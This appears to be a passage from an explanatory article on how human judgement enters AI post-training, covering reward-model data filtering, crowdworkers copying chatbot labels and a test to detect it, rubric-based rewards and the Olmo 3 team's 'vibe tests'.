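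Human judgement contributed most of the improvement in the reward model, but it contributed little when people lacked time and tools. In one round of the loop, filtering new data with models alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while filtering it with people raised it by 2.3. In another experiment, people who saw only the conversation and the two answers added 0.4 points, compared with 3.2 when they also had written guidelines, search engines and AI assistants.

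Fewer than 20 people produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, at $0.10 to $0.70 per label. That comes to roughly 100,000 labels, or about 0.4% of the final dataset. More than 99% of the original data contained prompts or answers written by models, so people were mostly judging machine-written text.

The method also limited what people could express. Raters followed guidelines that a model had drafted for each pair, prioritized objective questions, and discarded pairs they could not decide on. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this may leave out minority preferences.

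### Are human labels made by humans?

Human labels keep their advantage only if people actually make them. A 2023 study by Veselovsky and colleagues, cited in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025), estimated that as many as 40% of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk used language models to cheat on a summarising task. Writing a summary takes much more effort than choosing between two answers, so the figure may not apply to comparisons. But cheating with a model is harder to detect in comparisons, because a choice of A or B has no writing style to examine.

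When a rater copies a chatbot's choices, the developer overpays for labels it could have bought from the chatbot for less than a cent each. Copied labels also all share the chatbot's mistakes, so taking a majority vote no longer removes those mistakes.

Zhang and colleagues propose a test that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. The developer has a language model answer the same questions as the raters and groups the questions by the model's answer. Within each group, the developer measures how often two raters agree on the same question, then subtracts how often one rater's answer to a question matches the other's answer to a different question.

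This hypothetical example includes only questions on which the model chose A. Most people would prefer A on 70% of them and B on 30%. Two careful raters, each right 84% of the time, will agree on the same question 73% of the time. Their answers to two different questions will match 54% of the time, because both choose A fairly often. The careful rater's score is the difference, 0.19. A rater who copies the model always chooses A and matches a careful rater 64% of the time, whether or not the questions are the same, so their score is 0. Someone who copies half the time scores about 0.10.

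The test works best when the developer uses the same model as the copiers. In two datasets of subjective labels, after the researchers accounted for that model's choices, human answers were still more strongly related to each other than model answers were. But the model answers were also still somewhat related, so the test cannot rule out more elaborate cheating. The researchers simulated the cheaters, so the results do not show how many real raters cheat.

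Annotation rules sometimes allow raters to use AI. Liu and colleagues required raters to use a search engine when checking facts and let them consult language models, but banned relying entirely on a model. They counted the result as human annotation because a person made the final decision. The important difference is whether the rater adds anything to the model's choice, which the test by Zhang and colleagues also tries to measure.

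### What people supply instead of comparisons

People still supply many of the questions. About 302,000 (14%) of the 2.15 million prompts used for supervised fine-tuning of Olmo 3 Instruct came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Some of the chat prompts used for the model's reinforcement learning were exam questions with answers written by subject experts. Developers can use one such answer to score any number of attempts, whereas a comparison covers only two.

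Written criteria can also be reused. A rubric lists what a good answer to a particular prompt should do. Lambert gives the example of a museum curator who asks for five obscure artefacts for an exhibition on ancient mysteries. The rubric requires exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and period, and a brief history of each. It also contains softer principles, such as avoiding unnecessary detail.

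A judge model decides which of a rubric's criteria an answer meets, and a formula combines these decisions into a reward. In one of Lambert's examples, criteria have weights from 1 to 5, and common mistakes have weights of −1 or −2. A simple formula adds the weights of the criteria an answer meets and the mistakes it makes, then divides by the sum of the positive weights. Suppose a rubric has criteria worth 5, 3 and 1 and a mistake worth −2. An answer that meets the first and third criteria but makes the mistake earns (5 + 1 − 2)/9, or 0.44. One that meets the first two and avoids the mistake earns 8/9, or 0.89. Reinforcement learning then makes answers like the second more likely.

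Like a written comment, a rubric can carry far more information than a choice between two answers. But this information counts as human judgement only if a person decides the criteria. Lambert reproduces prompts that instruct language models to write rubrics, and one of these prompts includes an ideal answer for the model to work from. If an expert wrote that answer, the expert's knowledge reaches the reward through two models, one that writes the rubric and one that applies it.

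How much people need to contribute depends on whether a program can recognise a good answer. A program can grade a solution to a mathematics problem if it has the correct final answer, and it can check every step of a proof in a formal language without a reference answer. In these fields, extra human comparisons would mostly add noise. Programs have no comparable way to check a story or advice about a quarrel, and a judge model can only predict what people would approve of.

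Rewards that programs can check do not make up for this on their own. When the Olmo 3 developers trained a model only on precise instructions, it got better at following them but worse on AlpacaEval, a test of general chat. Mixing in other tasks, including chat scored by a judge model, prevented the decline. But AlpacaEval's judge is also a model, so its scores reflect a model's ratings rather than people's.

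People did judge the finished candidates. The Olmo 3 team tried out versions of each model in what they call "vibe tests", looking for faults that the benchmarks had missed. The testers almost always preferred versions that gave shorter, more direct answers, and the developers chose these for their usability even though they scored lower on some mathematics tests. The team had already limited the difference in length between preferred and rejected chat answers to 100 tokens, because both GPT-4.1 and the comparison of large and small models favoured long answers. A few employees thus corrected a bias in much of the automatic feedback without labelling the pairs themselves.
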